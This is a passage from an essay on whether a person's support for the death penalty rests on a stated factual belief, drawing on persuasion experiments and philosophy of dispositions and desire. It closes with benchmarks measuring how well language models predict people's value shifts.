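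It could also ask whether he would support executions more strongly if each one saved ten lives. If he would, deterrence matters to him to some extent, even though he would vote against repeal if executions deterred no one. Finally, it could ask when he would make an exception. Ben has already named one, a high rate of wrongful convictions, which a pollster who asked only about deterrence would have missed.

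## What happens to a value when the belief behind it changes

Ben's claim that he would favour executions even if they deterred nobody is a prediction, and people can be wrong about how new facts will affect them. Researchers can test such predictions by giving people the facts and asking for their views again. Many of these tests concern the death penalty because a Supreme Court justice made a similar prediction about the American public.

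### Justice Marshall's hypothesis

In 1972 Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in *Furman v. Georgia* that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment. He thought that if they knew the facts, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable", but he did not expect the facts to change the minds of people who wanted retribution. Social scientists call these claims the Marshall hypotheses. *Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt) reviews the early attempts to test them.

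In 1976 Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar gave 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. One set out the weaknesses of the argument that the death penalty deters crime, one described other problems with it, such as racial discrimination and botched executions, one combined the two, and one was about something else. Support for the death penalty fell substantially, but opponents did not become a majority. The session took an hour, which left no time for reflection or discussion.

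Later researchers gave participants more time. In a Canadian study of 39 undergraduates in 1981, students read a 3,500-word essay and other material and then met in discussion groups. About half had supported the death penalty at first. Afterwards 24% supported it and 71% opposed it, the largest shift in the early literature, though the sample was among the smallest. Robert Bohm and two colleagues reported a much smaller change in 1991, although 190 of their 272 Alabama students had taken a forty-hour course on the subject. Most of the class still favoured the death penalty at the end. The researchers had not assigned students to the course at random, so those who took it may have been more or less open to persuasion than the others. None of these results shows whether the changes lasted, because the researchers measured opinion soon after people read the essays or finished the course.

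Sarat and Vidmar's study and the one by Bohm's group also compared people who strongly endorsed retribution with people who did not. In both studies, support for the death penalty barely changed among those who strongly endorsed retribution and fell more among the others, as Marshall expected. If the pattern is real, the reasons people endorse help to predict how they will react to new facts, even if those reasons did not produce their views. However, a later classroom study, *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion: The Marshall Hypotheses Revisited* (2013), found that neither group of supporters changed its opinion after learning more.

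Clarke and colleagues argue that Marshall was wrong to think facts are irrelevant to retribution, because someone who believes murderers deserve to die has no reason to execute a person who has not murdered anyone. In a small pilot study, Clarke and colleagues gave people information about innocent prisoners on death row, including an estimate that American states had released one such prisoner for every five to seven they had executed. Support weakened among people at all starting points on the scale. Most became somewhat less supportive, and only a few changed their views dramatically.

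Ben is this kind of retributivist, because a high enough rate of wrongful convictions would change his vote. An essay on deterrence would not persuade him, so an experimenter who gave him one might conclude that no fact could change his mind.

### Mixed evidence

A famous experiment suggested that mixed evidence can strengthen the views people already hold. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students two studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one finding that it did and the other that it did not. Supporters and opponents each thought the study on their own side was better designed and more convincing. On average, supporters then reported that they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents that they had become less so. If people usually reacted this way, an adviser that gave Ben a fair summary of the research would only harden his view.

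The students had described how their own views had changed. Velez and Liu (2024) recount in *Confronting Core Issues* that researchers who measured attitudes directly failed to find the same polarization. A student who says she now favours the death penalty more may only be expressing her support for it.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, adapted the 1979 materials for a larger experiment. They recruited 683 online workers who had either said they favoured the death penalty and thought it reduced crime, or rejected both statements. Each participant read two invented research reports, each finding that executions reduced crime, that they increased it, or that the data showed no clear pattern. Participants then rated their support for the death penalty and their belief that it reduces crime, each from 1 to 7.

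Neither side moved away from the evidence on average. Opinions were not significantly more spread out among people who read one report on each side than among people who read two inconclusive ones. Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, and 23 of the 24 effects they estimated across the three subjects were in the direction of the evidence, although many were too small to distinguish from zero. They acknowledge that an average can hide individuals who react the other way. Still, an adviser has little reason to withhold evidence from Ben for fear of a backlash.

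### How much of the value follows the belief

Guess and Coppock measured belief and support separately, so their results also show how much support changed along with belief. The table gives the estimated effects of reading two reports on the same side rather than one on each side.

| | Change in belief that executions reduce crime | Change in support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, two unfavourable reports | −0.7 | −0.7 |
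| Supporters, two favourable reports | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Opponents, two unfavourable reports | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, two favourable reports | +0.6 | +0.1 |

When supporters of the death penalty read unfavourable reports, their support fell about as much as their belief that executions reduce crime. Opponents who read favourable reports became more inclined to think that executions reduce crime, but their support for the death penalty hardly increased. This fits with polls, in which few opponents give a lack of deterrence as their reason.

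The result for supporters is harder to reconcile with the polls, in which about seven in ten said they would favour the death penalty even if it did not lower the murder rate. Supporters who had read one report on each side averaged about 5.9 for support and 5.1 for belief. If their support kept falling at the same rate until their belief reached 1, it would end between 2 and 3, on the opposing side of the scale.

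That calculation probably exaggerates how much supporters depend on deterrence. The unfavourable reports found that executions *increased* crime, which counts against the death penalty more than finding no effect would. Losing the last points of belief may also reduce support less than losing the first, and the reports could have made the death penalty look bad for reasons unrelated to deterrence. All the participants also started out believing that it deterred crime, which many of Gallup's supporters may not have believed. Even so, the experiment suggests that supporters like Ann and Ben may depend on the belief more than they say.

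The average fall of 0.7 cannot show which supporters are like Ann. Every supporter could have changed a little, or a few could have changed a lot and the rest not at all. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly as the evidence accumulated.

Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019), in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, also found that factual information could reduce support for the death penalty. They published their predictions and analysis plan in advance, randomly assigned participants to two groups, and kept 405 of them. One group read statistical arguments against common beliefs about deterrence, cost and retribution. The other read arguments that the same beliefs clashed with things people already accept, for example that money should not decide whether someone lives or dies. Afterwards, the group that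 read the statistics was less supportive of the death penalty in general than the other group. The two groups differed less in their attitudes to retribution.

Miske and colleagues had no control group that read something unrelated, so the experiment shows that statistics worked better than appeals to consistency, but not how much either reduced overall support. The statistics came from the Death Penalty Information Center and made the case against deterrence seem stronger than the National Research Council's review would justify.

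In a further, unplanned analysis, support for the death penalty was more closely associated with believing that executions cost less than life imprisonment than with believing in deterrence or wanting revenge. Ann might therefore have a second factual reason that she never mentions. But people who already favour executions may also be more inclined to believe that executions save money, as Liu and Ditto's essay experiment would suggest.

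Sometimes a belief changes but the attitude that seemed to go with it stays the same. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his co-authors found that fact-checking a candidate corrected people's beliefs without changing their support for the candidate. This can be rational, since a voter can accept that a politician misstated a figure and still prefer his policies to his opponent's. Guess and Coppock report that in Nyhan's research on vaccines, correcting a misperception made people who were already averse to vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. Nyhan and Jason Reifler found the effect again in 2015, but Velez and Liu report that a direct replication of that study did not find it.

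Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found something similar in related political attitudes. People who hold one view often hold another that seems to belong with it, but in survey experiments, changing the first did not necessarily change the second. Data from millions of voters could show that belief in deterrence and support for executions usually go together, but a network model of Ben's values built on that data could still fail to predict whether changing his belief would change his support.

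### Arguments against what people care about most

Most people have not thought very hard about the death penalty, and they might defend a view more strongly if it mattered more to them. Velez and Liu therefore asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, an early large language model made by OpenAI, turned each answer into a statement that the participant could rate and then wrote arguments about it.

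In the first of five experiments, 1,782 people read four short arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down what they thought of them. Their average certainty beforehand was 97 out of 100. They resisted the opposing arguments. About 25% of the responses from people who saw only those arguments were disparaging, compared with 9% from people who saw only supportive ones. But afterwards, the strength of their positions differed between groups by less than 0.03 points on a seven-point scale.

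In the third experiment, the model wrote a full first-person paragraph disagreeing with each participant, and people who read these paragraphs then held their positions less strongly. Positions became stronger only in the last two experiments, when the model attacked them with vitriol. Tone would therefore matter when an adviser tested how firmly Ben held his view. If it began by insulting him, he might become more committed to executions, and the adviser would mistake his reaction to the insult for a lasting disposition.

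These experiments nearly test what happens to a value when its stated reason fails, but the model's counterarguments addressed people's positions without specifically targeting their reasons. Suppose a woman supports universal healthcare because she thinks it unfair that anyone should have to choose between medical care and other basic needs. If the model's counterargument is that waiting times would be longer, she can accept this, and even become a little less enthusiastic, without giving up her reason. If she keeps her position, the experiment does not show whether she would keep it without that reason.

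Inbar and colleagues tried different kinds of argument on absolute opponents of genetically modified food. According to slides for a 2019 talk, a moral counterargument changed the minds of 31% of them, while counterarguments about safety, naturalness and "playing God" each changed the minds of 9% to 18%.

So a third of these opponents gave up a position they had said no benefit could shift. The safety argument persuaded fewer of them than we might expect if, as Gray and Schein suggest, many had really been worried about safety, but some may not have believed it. The slides do not report what participants believed about safety after reading the arguments. An opponent who still thinks modified food causes disease after reading that it is safe has kept both her belief and her value, so we can't tell from her answer whether the value depends on the belief.

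To test Ben properly, researchers would record his reason, argue against that reason alone, check that he had stopped believing it, and only then ask him about the death penalty again. Guess and Coppock's experiment comes closest, because everyone in the group supporting the death penalty believed that executions reduced crime, and the researchers checked what happened to that belief. They did not ask whether reducing crime was anyone's main reason for supporting executions.

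### How well people predict their own steadfastness

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, compared the effect people thought a piece of information had on their attitudes with its actual effect. They showed the information to a randomly chosen group of participants, then asked everyone for an opinion. People who had seen it then answered again as if they had not, while the others saw it and answered again. The difference between the two groups' first answers gives the real average effect, and the difference between each person's two answers gives the effect as that person understands it.

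One example was Tony Cornish, a Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Reading about the accusation reduced Republicans' support for him by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, but their own pairs of answers implied a fall of only 1.07. Democrats' answers implied a fall of about half a point, but the real effect on them was close to zero, probably because few had been inclined to support him anyway.

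Graham and Coppock made 20 comparisons of this kind, using ten pieces of information and two parties. The two estimates differed significantly in six. Some of the groups were small enough that a sizeable error could go undetected, so the other 14 can't all be counted as successes.

When researchers asked people directly whether the information had made them more or less supportive, the answers pointed in the wrong direction in 12 of the 20 comparisons, compared with three when people gave two separate answers. Graham and Coppock attribute much of the problem to people using a question about change to say which side they are on. One of the ten pieces of information was that murder rates follow very similar trends in states with and without the death penalty. According to corrected figures in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, nine of 37 Republicans said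 this had made them more supportive of the death penalty. Asking for their current view first did not help in this case, as 13 of another 47 gave the same answer.

Memory is not much more reliable. Graham and Coppock cite long-term studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were. If a study of deterrence weakened Ben's support, he might sincerely say a month later that he had always had doubts.

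Real events allow a stricter test, because people can say in advance what they would do. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed the same Americans before and after a New York jury convicted Donald Trump of falsifying business records in May 2024. About one in ten of those who planned to vote for him had said they would do so if he was acquitted but not if he was convicted. These voters were weak supporters to begin with, and after the verdict they were no more likely to have abandoned him than voters who had given the same answers but were last interviewed just before it. Voters who had said they would support him whatever the verdict mostly kept supporting him.

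So people sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how much they will change. None of these studies took death penalty supporters who said they would keep their view, convinced them that executions deter nobody, and checked whether they kept it. The Trump voters suggest Ben may be right about himself, but they were predicting their reaction to news about a candidate, and party loyalty may have kept them from changing. The supporters in Guess and Coppock's study are a closer match for Ben, and their support fell along with their belief.

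This gives the adviser reason to be more cautious about Ben's prediction. The adviser had assumed that only 30% of people whose support rests on deterrence would say they would keep it anyway. If the true figure is 50%, the adviser's starting estimate would also rise to 45%, and after both of Ben's remarks it should be 34% confident, rather than 14%, that his support rests on deterrence. The 50% is still a guess, but the adviser can improve on it in Ben's case by recording how he would vote today and how likely he thinks it is that executions deter murder, going through the evidence with him, and asking him both questions again a few weeks later.

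## Whether a value that survives was ever based on the reason

Suppose Ben stops believing that executions deter murder after going through the evidence with the adviser, but still opposes repeal a few weeks later. Deterrence may still have been his original reason for opposing it. The philosopher Richard Chappell gives a similar example in *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009). A man who likes ice cream gets a painful "brain freeze" every time he eats it, and comes to dislike it. Later he learns how to avoid the pain, but the dislike it caused remains.

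Philosophers ask a similar question about what it takes to hold a belief *for* a particular reason. Bondy's *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) describes several answers. On the causal account, the reason must cause the belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* adds that it must do so in an appropriate way. A man who takes up the deterrence argument only to impress the woman who made it does not meet this condition. On the dispositional account, roughly, the person must be disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. Other accounts depend on whether the reason seems good to the person, or on what they would say in defence of the belief.

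The causal account implies that the man's dislike of ice cream is based on the pain, while the dispositional account implies that it no longer is. The friend's question to Ben fits the dispositional account, which suits an adviser that has to predict Ben's next vote. But the question can mislead even as a test of what Ben's support is based on now.

### Cara's two reasons

Cara favours the death penalty because she believes that it deters murder and that it costs less than keeping murderers in prison for life. Each belief adds 3 points to her support and nothing else adds any, so her value is 0 + 3 + 3. She gives life imprisonment a 2. (These numbers are invented too.)

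| What Cara believes about executions | Her support | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
| They deter murder and save money | 6 | Keep |
| They only save money | 3 | Keep |
| They only deter murder | 3 | Keep |
| They do neither | 0 | Repeal |

Cara supports executions only because she believes that they deter crime and save money. Her value is *overdetermined*, meaning that several reasons support it and any one of them would be enough. If a friend asks whether she would favour executions that deterred nobody, she will truthfully say yes, and she will say the same about executions that saved no money. The friend might wrongly conclude that neither belief matters to her and that she values executions for their own sake.

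Asking how strongly she would favour executions would help, because her score falls from 6 to 3 when she loses either belief. But reasons don't always add up like this. A swimmer may refuse to go into the sea because of jellyfish and a strong current. Either alone would make her refuse outright, so she is no keener to swim once the jellyfish have gone. To find out that her refusal depends on these dangers, we would have to ask whether she would swim in a sea with neither.

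The adviser also has to remove the reasons one at a time, because removing them all together can hide a difference between two people. Suppose Ann also mentions the cost of prison, although it adds nothing to her support, which is 0 + 6 + 0. If Ann and Cara each lost both beliefs, their support would fall to 0. Removing one belief at a time would show that Ann's support needs the belief about deterrence to survive and Cara's doesn't.

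Five beliefs can be true or false in 32 combinations, and few people would sit through 32 questions. The adviser could first suppose that all five are false, then restore each one by itself to see whether it is enough, and finally remove each one while the other four stay true to see whether the person needs it. That takes 11 questions, though it could still miss beliefs that matter only in particular combinations.

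Even a complete set of answers might not show which reason moved Cara when she last voted. *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork* summarises a similar dispute among Kant's readers about people who do the right thing from several motives. Richard Henson thinks an act has moral worth if the motive of duty would have been enough by itself to produce it. Barbara Herman requires duty to be the primary motive. Noa Latham objects that it makes no sense for someone to have several motives and be moved by only one. Both of Cara's beliefs pass a test like Henson's. If Herman is right that one motive can produce an act while others are present, Cara may have voted because of deterrence alone, even though the cost of prison would also have been enough.

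### A question that changes the person

When we suppose that a person learns a fact is false, the supposition may also change the person. This is a form of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978 and which Railton tried to avoid in his theory of a person's good. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* gives the example of a shy chameleon that is green but blushes red when people look at it, so the colour they would see is not the colour it is now.

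Ann might have to read criminology for a year before she was convinced that executions deter nobody. She would also learn about botched executions and innocent prisoners, which might turn her against the death penalty even if deterrence had never mattered to her. A campaigner might convince Ben by hounding him for months, and Ben might then keep supporting executions out of resentment. In both cases, an accurate prediction of the person's vote would describe someone whose outlook had changed.

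Suikkanen describes a solution by the philosopher Michael Smith that resembles Railton's. A bad-tempered squash player would hit his opponent if he tried to shake hands after losing. A perfectly rational version of him would stay calm and shake hands, but would want the actual player to avoid the handshake. Making the person who judges more rational no longer changes the situation being judged.

Ann's adviser can separate the two in a similar way. It could tell her about another state where executions prevent no murders and ask how she thinks that state should vote, given her present outlook. This is a better test of what her support rests on today. But to predict how she will vote after a year of reading, the adviser needs to consider how the reading would change her.

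### Finks and masks

The philosopher C. B. Martin pointed out that testing a disposition can destroy it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. For example, a live wire's power to electrocute is finkish if touching the wire trips a circuit breaker before enough current flows to kill.

Ann's readiness to stop supporting the death penalty could be finkish too. If she read about the deterrence study in a newspaper, her support might gradually fade. But when her friend asks whether she would still favour executions, she feels accused of not caring about victims. Within minutes she decides that the purpose of the death penalty is to stand by victims' families. She says she would keep her view, which is now true but wasn't before her friend asked.

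Lewis notes that a fink can work by interrupting a process that has already begun. If Ann hesitates before defending her view, the adviser has some evidence that deterrence did matter to her. The adviser could test this more gently by giving her the study without mentioning the referendum and asking about her vote some weeks later.

A *masked* disposition remains in place while something stops it from showing. Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* gives the example of a fragile glass cup with packing inside that keeps it from breaking when struck. The cup is still fragile, because it would break without the packing. Ann's husband might mask her disposition in the same way. If he fervently supports executions and is sitting beside her, she may say she would vote to keep them, even though she would vote for repeal if she were alone.

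The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports that Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed cup is disposed to break when struck, and say only that it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. The adviser can avoid this dispute by specifying the relevant conditions. Ann will mark her ballot alone, so the adviser should ask her when she is alone.

Lewis also describes a glass that, when struck, loses the structure that made it fragile and immediately gains a different one that makes it just as fragile. The glass then breaks because of its new structure. Ben's case may be similar, since he may never have thought about what murderers deserve until his friend removed deterrence as a reason. His support would then survive because of a reason he acquired during the conversation. The adviser could look for earlier remarks about desert, such as comments on other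 trials, before concluding that this had been his reason all along.

### A value that disappears

A person may value something for its own sake and still stop valuing it when they lose a belief, so it would be the opposite mistake to assume that they valued it only as a means. Ed believes that murderers deserve to die, and he wants them to get what they deserve. He also thinks that a state may kill people only if this protects somebody. If he learned that executions protect nobody, his support would fall from 6 to 0, just as Ann's would. But unlike Ann, he wanted executions for their own sake, provided that they protected somebody.

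*Desires with Presuppositions* (Chappell 2008) discusses McDaniel and Bradley's account of such desires. They hold that every desire has an object and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is *cancelled*, like a bet on a race that does not take place. For example, someone may want ice cream later if they still feel like it then. If they no longer do, they won't be disappointed to go without it.

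Chappell thinks this idea is easy to overuse. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary wish for a friend to be happy is conditional on that happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell replies that he would still want his friend to be happy, but this wish would be outweighed by his desire to prevent the deaths, and he would regret his friend's unhappiness. In a comment on the post, Bradley agreed that this seemed the better description.

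Regret would be informative in Ed's case too. If he votes for repeal but thinks it's a pity that murderers will live, his desire for retribution has probably been outweighed, and he may support harsh prison sentences. If he has no regrets, that desire has more likely been cancelled.

Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, doubts that we need a separate category of cancelled desires. In one example, Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. McDaniel and Bradley think it is wrong to say that his earlier desire was satisfied. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has several meanings. What Tom wanted did happen, but eating could not end his desire in the normal way because the desire was already gone.

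An adviser could record the condition on Ed's support without settling this dispute. Shaw quotes a remark by Wittgenstein that is more useful to the adviser. If a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite for an apple, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch. Similarly, the news that ends someone's support for executions may have nothing to do with what they wanted executions for.

The adviser can distinguish Ann from Ed by offering a substitute. Chappell notes that if we want something merely as a means, anything equally effective will do. Suppose the state offers life imprisonment with a policing programme that would prevent exactly as many murders as executions do, at the same cost. Ann should be happy to accept, but Ed should refuse as long as he believes executions protect people, because the programme would not give murderers what he thinks they deserve.

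Ed's desire might also be what Chappell calls *contingent*. He might want murderers executed whether or not this protects anyone, but have a psychological quirk that makes him lose the desire when he stops believing in deterrence. He would react to the news as he would if his desire were conditional. But if executions deter nobody and he never finds out, an adviser that helped him save the death penalty would give him what he wanted if his desire was contingent, but not if it was conditional. The adviser could ask him, "If you learned in twenty years that these executions had never protected anyone, would you feel that you had got what you wanted?"

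### Four explanations of survival

Ben's value might survive the loss of his belief in deterrence for at least four reasons, and the adviser would need different evidence for each.

| Why the value survives | What to ask or observe | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has a second reason | Have him suppose that all the facts he relies on are false at once | His support falls, although it survived each supposition separately |
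| He values executions intrinsically | Offer him a policy with the same effects but no executions | He refuses, and can say what the policy lacks |
| Inertia or loyalty to a group | Ask him to apply his principle to an unfamiliar case, and see what he does when his friends change sides | He won't apply the principle, or his support changes with theirs |
| He doesn't believe the supposition | Ask how many murders executions prevented in the case he imagined | He gives a number above zero |

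The last of these is probably the easiest to detect, since people who haven't accepted a supposition will often say so if asked, as the students who read about Julie and Mark did. An intrinsic value is much harder to establish, because the adviser can remove only the beliefs it knows about, and any support that remains may rest on a belief nobody has mentioned. Ben's 5 points seemed intrinsic until his friend asked him about wrongful convictions.

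An intrinsic value can also be hard to tell from inertia, because one can turn into the other. Chappell supposes that the man with brain freeze eventually dislikes ice cream for itself, without any thought of pain. Ben could likewise have first supported executions because he wanted fewer murders, then come to want them for their own sake after defending them for twenty years. If he now applies a principle of desert to new cases and stands by it when his friends change their minds, the adviser has good evidence that he holds the principle, however he acquired it.

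The explanations can also be true together. Part of Ben's support might rest on desert and part on loyalty to his friends. He might then keep his view if only one of these changed and lose it if both did. This is the same problem as Cara's.

### What several questions can show

Defenders of the counterfactual test can point out that most remedies for its errors are further counterfactual questions. Answers to four questions would distinguish Ann, Ben, Cara and Ed, even though all of them could say, "I favour the death penalty because it deters murder."

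| | If executions deterred nobody | If they saved no money | If they did neither | If a substitute had the same effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Gives up her view | Keeps it | Gives it up | Accepts |
| Ben | Keeps his view | Keeps it | Keeps it | Refuses |
| Cara | Keeps her view | Keeps it | Gives it up | Accepts |
| Ed | Gives up his view | Keeps it | Gives it up | Refuses |

No two rows are the same. With time to reflect, people can also imagine each case properly, notice assumptions they have added, and correct hasty answers. The adviser should therefore learn more from a set of suppositions considered this way than from a single stated reason.

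The reply succeeds on those terms, but the comparison somewhat favors the test. If the adviser may ask Cara four questions, a defender of stated reasons should be allowed to ask her for all her reasons, and she would probably mention the cost of prison. The adviser needs that list too, because otherwise it would not know to ask what she would want if executions saved no money. Her answers to such questions are still predictions, which experiments have shown can be wrong.

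Reflection gives Ben time to imagine a world without deterrence, but he may also use that time to find a new reason for executions. The adviser should therefore ask for his reasons before it asks him to suppose anything, then compare them with the reasons he gives afterwards.

If Ben's support survived all four questions and a few weeks' thought, the adviser could reasonably predict that another study of deterrence would not change his vote. But the adviser could not tell him that deterrence had never been his reason, because his support might once have depended on it.

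## Whether language models can tell what a value depends on

Four questions were enough to tell Ann, Ben, Cara and Ed apart, but few people would answer four questions about every belief behind every value. An adviser built on a language model would have to guess most of the answers from what the person had already told it. Researchers have begun to test how well models make such guesses, but most of the tests measure a slightly different ability from the one Ben's adviser would need.

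### Predicting what people say they would think

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly. They recruited Americans online to fill in questionnaires and talk to an interviewing chatbot about three policies: universal healthcare, surveillance cameras, and allowing taller blocks of flats in low-rise neighbourhoods. After discarding unreliable data, they used the answers of the remaining 54 people to write 356 questions about participants' current views and 1,386 about how those views would shift if the facts were different.

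In one of the housing questions, a participant first rates from 1 to 10 how much they support taller buildings in their neighbourhood. They then imagine that the city has allowed more flats, that rents (including their own) have fallen by 10 to 15%, and that it has become easier to find a decent place to live. They rate their support again, and rate from 1 to 5 the influence of each of five reasons, such as traffic, noise, or the need for more homes. The language model receives the interview, some facts about the person, and their earlier survey answers, and predicts the new ratings. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale.

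The paper prints one interview, either anonymised or simulated, with a homeowner who opposes taller buildings for fear of crime. When the chatbot asks about affordability, the homeowner agrees that rents would probably fall but adds, "But at what cost? The safety of the people!" A model that understood this reason should predict that lower rents would make little difference to the homeowner's view. But the question is a poor fit for someone who pays no rent and so may find it hard to imagine their rent falling. None of the five reasons the homeowner has to rate mentions crime, either.

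To find out how consistent people are, Li and colleagues asked some participants the same questions again two weeks later and used the answers of 13 of them. The table compares these 13 people's consistency with the accuracy of several models.

| | Current views | Views under a supposition |
|---|---|---|
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 67.6% |
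| GPT-5.1 | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 58.2% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Guessing at random | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The models predicted people's current views fairly well. When predicting people's answers under a supposition, even the best model was 17 points less accurate than people's own earlier answers, and GPT-5-mini did no better than a program that predicted the most common answer for everyone. The newest of these models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025, so newer ones may do better.

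Most of the mistakes about direction came from failing to predict that an answer would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an answer would change only 49% of the time, compared with 80% for people answering again. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. An adviser with this bias would conclude that too many people are like Ben. It would expect Ann to keep supporting executions whatever she learned about deterrence, and might never ask her.

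Longer interviews did not help the models predict these shifts. In another experiment, with interviews about cameras, removing a person's first seven answers made predictions much worse, but replacing everything after them with small talk about the weather did not. People had apparently given their most informative reasons early.

Li and colleagues also tested what happened when GPT-4o saw the wrong interview.

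| What GPT-4o saw | Current views | Views under a supposition |
|---|---|---|
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Somebody else's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| Only facts such as age, income and housing | 58.5% | 39.8% |

What a person said about one topic barely helped GPT-4o predict their current views on another, and did not help much in predicting how those views would shift. Li and colleagues conclude that models match remarks to questions on the same subject without forming a consistent picture of the person. That would be a serious problem for de Font-Reaulx's proposal that an AI should infer people's values from their other values. One participant's interviews suggest that there were connections between topics that a model could have used. This person objected to redistribution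 when discussing both healthcare and housing, and their fear of crime led them to oppose new flats and favour cameras.

Still, a friend who had heard someone talk only about cameras might also struggle to guess their views on housing. Li and colleagues compared the models with people answering for themselves, not with people guessing about others, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the models' shortcomings.

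A bigger limitation for Ben's adviser is that the correct answers are replies to hypothetical questions. A model with a perfect score would have predicted what Ben told his friend, not what he would do if he stopped believing in deterrence. The people who answered again two weeks later were consistent, but they could have made the same wrong prediction about themselves both times.

### Predicting real changes of mind

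Pohl, Mehta and colleagues avoided this problem in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (July 2026) by recording actual changes of view. In their study, 391 people in Britain rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, rated their agreement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then played each participant, using the person's starting view, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

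Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed no significant overall lean for or against the statements, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.68 and GPT-5.2 at 0.73. The models' answers changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts.

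The models could not predict which comments a person would find convincing. The correlation between their rankings and people's was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. They also tended to favour the same comments whichever person they were simulating, while real participants disagreed with one another. Ranking three comments is a crude measure, and people may be wrong about which one persuaded them. But an adviser can't tell what a person's value depends on without predicting which arguments would matter to that person. A model that mostly ranks arguments by their general appeal would predict that the deterrence study would have the same effect on Ann and Ben.

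The models' predictions depended on having participants' initial views. When the models had to guess those views from participants' other details, all six got them wrong, and then got the final views wrong too. Leaving out the demographic and personality data made no consistent difference in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way. Ben's adviser should therefore ask him what he thinks about executions before it infers anything from his age or his job.

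The models' tendency to change too often seems to contradict the HugAgent result. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), by Proma, Druckman and colleagues, reports the same tendency. In that study, 12 openly available models played the parts of 341 people who had rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. The models generally revised their ratings by more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 followed the other ratings more closely.

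The difference may come from how the researchers set up the task. In HugAgent, the model worked from an interview in which the person explained their position at length. In the other two studies, it worked from a short profile and had just read something that invited a response. Pohl and colleagues suspect that mentioning the option of changing one's mind makes a model more likely to change position, though they did not test this. If so, developers could not fix the problem by making every model slightly more or less likely to change position. They would have to measure the error in the setting where people will use the adviser.

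A model may also do better if it keeps an explicit record of which beliefs support which. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a simulated person with such a record. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, the record might include the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. When someone argues with the simulated person, a language model splits the argument into claims and identifies the beliefs each one bears on. The program adjusts the probabilities of those beliefs, which changes the probability of the main claim. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

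Another language model rated how human the conversations seemed, from 0 to 100. The simulated person scored 81 and real people scored 80. An ordinary language model playing the same part scored 65, and one that could read the network of beliefs but did not update it step by step scored 64. Scores improved when a separate program did the updating, but not when the model was just given a description of the connections.

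This is encouraging for people who want to model a value together with its supporting beliefs. But a conversation can seem human without resembling any particular human. A simulated Ben who stopped supporting the death penalty after a good argument about deterrence might get a high rating, even though the real Ben would still support it. The program would need Ben's own network of beliefs, which the adviser would still have to learn from him.

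### Learning the value or the surface feature

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An AI assistant might learn that she wants to understand her treatment or that she prefers family doctors, since her past choices fit both. The assistant has to decide between these explanations when she needs a specialist. If it has wrongly learned that she prefers family doctors, it could steer her away from a surgeon who explains things well.

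*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that first joins two features and then separates them. The model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user who always prefers options that combine a certain value with a certain surface feature. In the paper's introductory example, the user prefers AI legal tools that avoid harming people and adapt to their users over tools that correct past errors and never change their methods. The researchers then swap the surface features, and the model has to say whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but never changes, or one that corrects errors and adapts.

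The nine models in the test, none newer than April 2025, followed the value 30% of the time on average, and the best followed it 40% of the time. Random guessing would have followed it half the time, so the models were relying on the surface feature. Seeing 40 choices helped no more than seeing five, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they focused on the surface features when reasoning.

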